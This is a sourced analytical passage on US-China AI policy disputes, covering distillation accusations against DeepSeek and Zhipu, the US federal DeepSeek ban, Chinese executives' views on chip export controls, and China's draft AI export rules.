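The US government attributes DeepSeek's low costs to distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. The developer's model gains some of the stronger model's skills without the developer having to pay for all the research and computing behind them. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese developers, including Zhipu, of large-scale distillation.

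In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had used American models' outputs since at least late 2024 to train its V3 and R1 models, and that its $5.6 million training cost was misleading because it left out the true cost of that data. They also thought the Chinese government probably knew.

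The agencies list GPT-5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and about seven months after R1. Its outputs can't have gone into the original R1, though DeepSeek could have used them in later updates. The error weakens the list as evidence about the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous, but doesn't refute the wider charge of distillation.

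China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation as groundless the next day. A spokesperson said distillation was common practice worldwide and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry thus linked the dispute to the chip controls.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a November Reuters article republished by AsiaOne, describes how the US and China argued over distillation in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. A US official said Washington saw industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese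 developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Reuters also explained why distillation appeals to companies short of compute. A former Alibaba engineer said a team can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times. In one published example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. It can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

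If the agencies are even partly right, Liang's figure of one-twentieth overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because American companies paid for some of the compute behind its results. His basic complaint still holds, because a company that distils also needs chips to train and run its models. DeepSeek's published design work is still evidence of its efficiency, because distillation does not explain the memory savings in V2.

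### The federal ban on DeepSeek

In October 2026 Beijing objected to a different US restriction on DeepSeek. In late July the Department of Homeland Security had ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products developed using DeepSeek, and to remove them from their systems. It made the order public on 19 October, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026), an Associated Press report. The department's concerns included DeepSeek's servers in China and the possibility that Chinese authorities could access sensitive American data. The order also covers products built on DeepSeek's open-weight models, although these concerns apply less when an American company runs the models itself.

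The Commerce Ministry urged Washington to withdraw the ban at once and said Chinese AI companies provided safe and reliable services, according to China Daily's *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (2026). The ministry accused the US of using national security as a cover for "suppression and containment", a phrase quoted in Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026). DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. The language of containment came from the Chinese government rather than from Liang, who in 2024 had described the chip bans simply as a problem for his company.

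### What Liang leaves out

ChinaTalk observed that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour investor meeting. Liang told investors that once models could keep learning as people do, they would be able to develop their own successors, a gradual process he called a singularity. He presented this automation of AI research as a goal, though it is one of the dangers that Western safety frameworks most often cover.

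The silence suggests that neither Liang nor his investors considered those dangers important to the company's prospects. It is poor evidence of what DeepSeek does about safety, since the meeting was about funding and the investors asked many of the questions. It also doesn't support the idea that Liang sees Western safety rules as a way to contain China, because he spoke at length about American advantages and the shortage of chips and could have complained about safety rules too.

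## What do Robin Li, Kai-Fu Lee and Zhipu say about the controls, and do they link them to safety rules?

Robin Li has told investors since 2023 that Baidu can manage under the chip controls, although he once warned that they would slow Chinese AI in the long run. Kai-Fu Lee has called the controls a mixed blessing and, reportedly, a failure. Zhipu says the US had no factual basis for putting it on the Entity List. All three sound less troubled than Liang Wenfeng, who regards compute as the main bottleneck. When discussing the controls, none of the three describes Western safety rules as part of the same policy.

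### Baidu's changing reasons for confidence

In November 2023, a month after the US tightened the controls, Li told investors that Baidu had enough AI chips to keep improving its Ernie model for another one or two years. He also expected Baidu's reserves and other suppliers to cover inference (running a finished model for users), which takes less powerful chips than training. He was less confident about the long run, saying that difficulty in getting the most advanced chips would inevitably affect the pace of AI development in China, according to *US chip export rules to have limited impact on Baidu* (Fan, 2023). Baidu was already looking for alternatives, according to *Baidu Is Looking for AI Chip Alternatives* (Liu, 2023).

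Three months later, Robin Li told another earnings call that the near-term impact was "minimal" (Li Dan 2024, *Baidu*). He again said the reserve would last one or two years, so either Baidu had bought more chips since or the figure was imprecise. He accepted that Baidu might not get the most advanced chips in future, but said its software would let it train models efficiently on weaker ones. He described this as an advantage over Baidu's domestic rivals, who face the same shortage.

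By May 2025 the US had blocked the H20, and Baidu gave a different reason for confidence. Shen Dou, who runs its cloud business, told analysts that Chinese chips and software would be a strong foundation for long-term innovation, according to Business Recorder's *Baidu says domestic tech will shield AI push from US curbs* (2025). This was nearly the opposite of Li's long-term forecast in 2023. A month before Shen spoke, Li had said that a cluster of 30,000 of Baidu's own Kunlun P800 chips could train models like DeepSeek's.

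In a January 2026 interview with TIME, Li said applications matter more than chips or models alone, and contrasted China's practical approach with an American "Manhattan Project" to build AGI (Campbell, 2026, *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*). If the contest is over useful products, a company can do well without the largest stock of chips. This position is reasonable, and it also suits Baidu, which sells digital presenters and runs robotaxis.

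He took the argument further at Baidu's annual conference in November 2026. He said that demand for compute used to come mainly from training, but that training and inference now matter equally. He expects inference to drive demand for AI chips in the long term. The remarks appear in a promotional feature on the website of the Chinese business magazine Caixin, so Baidu probably influenced how they were presented.

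Baidu also earns money by renting out compute. Its revenue from cloud access to AI chips rose 191% in a year, according to Yicai's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026). It expects its next chip, the Kunlun M100, to be ready for mass production by the end of 2026, according to Eastmoney's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026). A shortage of American chips makes Baidu's own models harder to train, but it probably also brings customers to its cloud and chip businesses. Liang's company doesn't get this benefit, because it buys chips and does not sell them.

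On 17 November, a day after Washington announced its rule on rented compute, Li warned at a business summit in Shenzhen that AI could become a bubble if it did not raise companies' revenue or profit. EconoTimes' *Baidu CEO Warns AI Could Become a Bubble* (2026) reports his view that most businesses had yet to see such gains. Li's concern here is demand for AI, which more chips would not solve.

Li and Shen made most of their comments about the controls in answer to investors and analysts, who wanted to know whether Baidu's business was safe. Li had little to gain from his 2023 warning, so it is better evidence of what he thought than the reassurances around it.

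### Kai-Fu Lee's mixed verdict

Lee's company, 01.AI, prepared for the controls the same way Baidu did. It stockpiled Nvidia chips when it became clear that a ban was coming, according to *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'* (Rai, 2024). Alibaba, one of its investors, supplied more Nvidia H100s, and 01.AI added some slightly less powerful H800s. Lee said the H100s had entered China legally and that his engineers got as much out of them as they could. 01.AI's early models are thus evidence of good engineering, but not evidence that a Chinese company can do without American chips.

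In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek's breakthrough, Lee told Reuters that the controls were a "double edged sword" that caused short-term problems but forced Chinese companies to innovate. He said China had previously been six to nine months behind in everything, but was now perhaps three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few areas. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried the interview.

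Lee explained China's original lag more fully in a talk that December, *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World* (US-Asia Technology Management Center, 2025). Before ChatGPT, he said, Chinese technology companies hesitated to pay for large language models because they saw no clear way to make money from them, and researchers working on them at Baidu and Alibaba could not get the thousand or more chips they needed. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a month after the first controls, so by his account China was behind before the controls could have had much effect.

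Lee also said 01.AI stopped building large foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build products, for lack of money. He said American companies were heading towards spending a trillion dollars on training and Chinese companies towards a billion, and he saw no prospect of raising even the billion. 01.AI turned to business software instead, which left it less dependent on advanced chips than DeepSeek or Zhipu.

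In a later interview, Capgemini's *Open vs. closed AI models*, Lee again called the controls a "double-edged sword" and said "the jury is still out" on what they had achieved. He said Chinese companies spend less than 10% as much on training as the top American companies and produce models that are 90–95% as capable, six to nine months later. He did not say how he measured capability, and a model that scores 95% as well on an easy test may be much further behind on hard problems.

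His harshest reported criticism of the controls came at the World AI Conference in July 2026, where he reportedly said that they had "failed" to contain China and that any chip shortage came from frugality or insufficient supply. The source is an "AI-verified" profile on the website that hosts the transcript of his December talk. The profile is weak evidence that he used the word "failed", and weaker evidence that he said "contain", which it does not present as a quotation.

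In a November 2026 interview, Kai-Fu Lee said it is a misconception that the controls are the main reason Chinese companies build models that need less compute (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*). He said they are frugal because they care more about profit than about reaching AGI first. He also said the controls shaped their strategy of doing more with fewer resources. He seems to regard the controls as one cause of Chinese efficiency and commercial caution as a bigger one.

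In that interview Lee estimated that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind. His estimate of the lag has not shrunk since March 2025 and may have grown, though his earlier three-month figure applied only to some technologies. Whether this lag means the controls have failed depends on their purpose. They have not stopped China from building good models, but BIS has also said it wants to preserve American superiority, and a lag of up to a year does not show that the controls have failed to do that.

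### The delays of November 2026

Tencent and Alibaba gave investors bad news when they reported earnings just after Washington announced the rule on rented compute. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it would now take longer to train the next version of the company's Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). According to TMTPost, he explained that Tencent faced limits on both the compute it rents and the compute it builds itself.

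Tencent had previously sounded much like Baidu. In 2023 it said its stock of Nvidia chips would sustain Hunyuan for the foreseeable future, as Fan reported, and in May 2025 its executives again said stockpiles would shield the company. These assurances may have been accurate at the time, but they were a poor guide to the next few years.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expected cloud revenue growth to slow to between 30% and 45%, then recover to 50% or more by 2028. AI and cloud revenue had grown 53% in the latest quarter. He said it was too early to know how the rule would affect Alibaba's Qwen models. He also said Alibaba's own chips could already train very large models, but he did not expect chip production to increase substantially until 2027 or 2028.

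The reports support Li's distinction between training and inference. Tencent's strategy chief, James Mitchell, saw no impact on the cloud business because it mainly runs inference, for which the company needs surprisingly few Chinese chips. Lau's delay was in training. Li's 2023 warning about the long run has therefore proved more accurate than Shen's optimism in 2025, at least for the industry as a whole. Baidu may suffer less than Tencent because it makes its own chips.

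Tencent's and Alibaba's spending is harder to reconcile with Lee's emphasis on frugality. Tencent's quarterly capital spending rose 527% in a year to 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion), and Ganglani put Alibaba's at 50.5 billion yuan, up 60%. Neither company looks short of money or unwilling to spend it. Frugality may explain the choices of a start-up like 01.AI, but Tencent said it would need more time despite spending far more than before.

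Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, published by SemiAnalysis, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China despite the controls. A researcher cited in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) estimated that about a third of the AI compute inside China comes from smuggled chips, another third from Chinese-made chips, and the rest from chips that the US licensed or that arrived before the controls. The researcher called the estimate uncertain, especially for smuggling.

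These figures give Lee's reported verdict some support, since a ban that lets through so many chips has partly failed. But the controls still leave Chinese companies with much less compute than they want. The same researcher estimated that the US has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China 10%, and that prices for controlled chips inside China have risen, which suggests they have become scarcer.

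This is all early evidence, since Tencent and Alibaba were forecasting the effects of a rule that was only days old. A company may also find it easier to explain a delay if it can blame a foreign government. Still, both companies gave investors unwelcome news, which makes their warnings more credible than earlier assurances.

### Zhipu on the Entity List

The US government put Zhipu on the Entity List less than eight months after the company signed the Seoul commitments. The notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, took effect on 16 January 2025 and listed ten companies in the Zhipu group. Six are in Beijing and the other four are in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen.

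According to the notice, the companies advance China's "military modernization through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It gives no further details, such as a project, military customer or product. A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which organisations to list. The legal standard is reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that an organisation acts against American national security or foreign policy interests, or may come to do so. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one.

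BIS applies a presumption of denial to licence applications for exports to Zhipu. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, a newsletter article on the listing, says Zhipu also received a "Footnote 4" designation, which would extend the licence requirement to many foreign-made products containing American technology. The Federal Register's main entry for Zhipu has no such footnote, so this appears to be wrong.

Zhipu replied on 15 January, before the notice took effect. In Geopolitechs' translation, the company strongly opposed the decision and said it "lacks factual basis". It described its spin-off from Tsinghua University, its open-source releases and its chatbot, which it said had helped tens of millions of people. It did not specifically mention the military allegation. Neither side published evidence that would let an outsider judge which was right.

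Zhipu also said in its reply that the listing would not materially affect its business, because it had all the core technology it needed to build large models. This claim has some support, since nearly a year and a half after the listing Zhipu released GLM-5.2, the open-weight model whose capabilities CAISI rated highly.

The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with three trillion parameters, in November 2026, but instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion. American developers' measures against distillation had already delayed GLM-5.5, and the rule on rented compute could push its release into 2027. EconoTimes also reports a delay but attributes it only to the latest restrictions. Neither account cites a statement by Zhipu.

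If the first explanation is right, Zhipu depended more on American technology than it admitted in 2025. Anthropic said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models and linked them to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Even so, the delay does not refute what Zhipu said about the Entity List, because the rule on rented compute covers all companies headquartered in China and would apply to Zhipu even if it were not listed.

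The US grounds for listing Zhipu also suggest that Washington did not use safety as an excuse. The notice does not mention the company's safety testing or the Seoul commitments. Zhipu's missing safety framework cannot have been the reason either, since the deadline for publishing it was still weeks away. Signing the commitments also did not protect Zhipu from being listed. A Chinese company could reasonably resent that, but that complaint is different from the claim that the safety rules are a trap.

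### China's own AI export controls

In October 2026 Beijing proposed its own export controls, citing safety as one reason. The draft from the commerce and science ministries covers 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents, computing clusters and chip designs, according to *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs* (Stan, 2026). It would restrict the export of weights, source code and other core parts of any model that has at least two trillion parameters or ranks among the world's top ten in tests of qualities such as performance and safety.

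The exemptions are broad. Companies could still publish open-source code and research and serve foreign users through apps and websites. Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, but a company using its own cloud servers could get a licence automatically. Public comments closed on 15 November. A temporary rule already requires companies to register before exporting anything on the list.

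A ministry spokesperson said the plan was meant to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", and did not target any country or company. Beijing's plan therefore links export controls to AI safety, which the US notice on Zhipu does not do. Zhipu's planned GLM-5.5 would exceed the size threshold, but the company could keep publishing its largest models worldwide if the final rules apply the open-source exemption to open weights.

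The draft also makes it awkward for a Chinese company to argue that safety is just a pretext for trade restrictions, because its own government now cites safety as a reason to restrict trade.

### Does any company call safety rules a pretext?

None of these remarks by Li, Shen, Lee or Zhipu describes Western safety rules as a pretext for containing China. This is only weak evidence of what Li, Shen and Lee think, since most of the questions they answered were about chips, money and competition. It is stronger evidence of Zhipu's view, because the US had just sanctioned the company, which had signed an international safety text and brought up safety itself. Zhipu could easily have linked the sanction to safety rules, but it promised to keep to "the highest safety standards" and to continue taking part in global AI competition.

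Geopolitechs translated a Chinese blogger who reacted more angrily to the listing, writing that every attempt to "surround and contain us" would only push China towards independent research. The blogger was not speaking for Zhipu, and complained about technological dominance without mentioning safety rules.

Chinese officials used similar language about the federal ban on DeepSeek and the November chip rule. Both times they were objecting to American restrictions on Chinese companies, not to the Seoul commitments or the safety frameworks that Western developers publish. So even when they accused the United States of containment, they were not claiming that safety and chip policy are one plan.

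Eric Xu, an executive at Huawei, which signed the AIIA commitments, has come closer to dismissing Western concerns about safety. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026, during a debate about slowing AI development, he said Chinese laboratories could not yet perceive the risks that American ones report and should build faster. A company that followed this advice would probably put less effort into testing for severe risks. But Xu's reason was that Chinese models are behind, and he did not accuse American laboratories of inventing the risks to hold China back.
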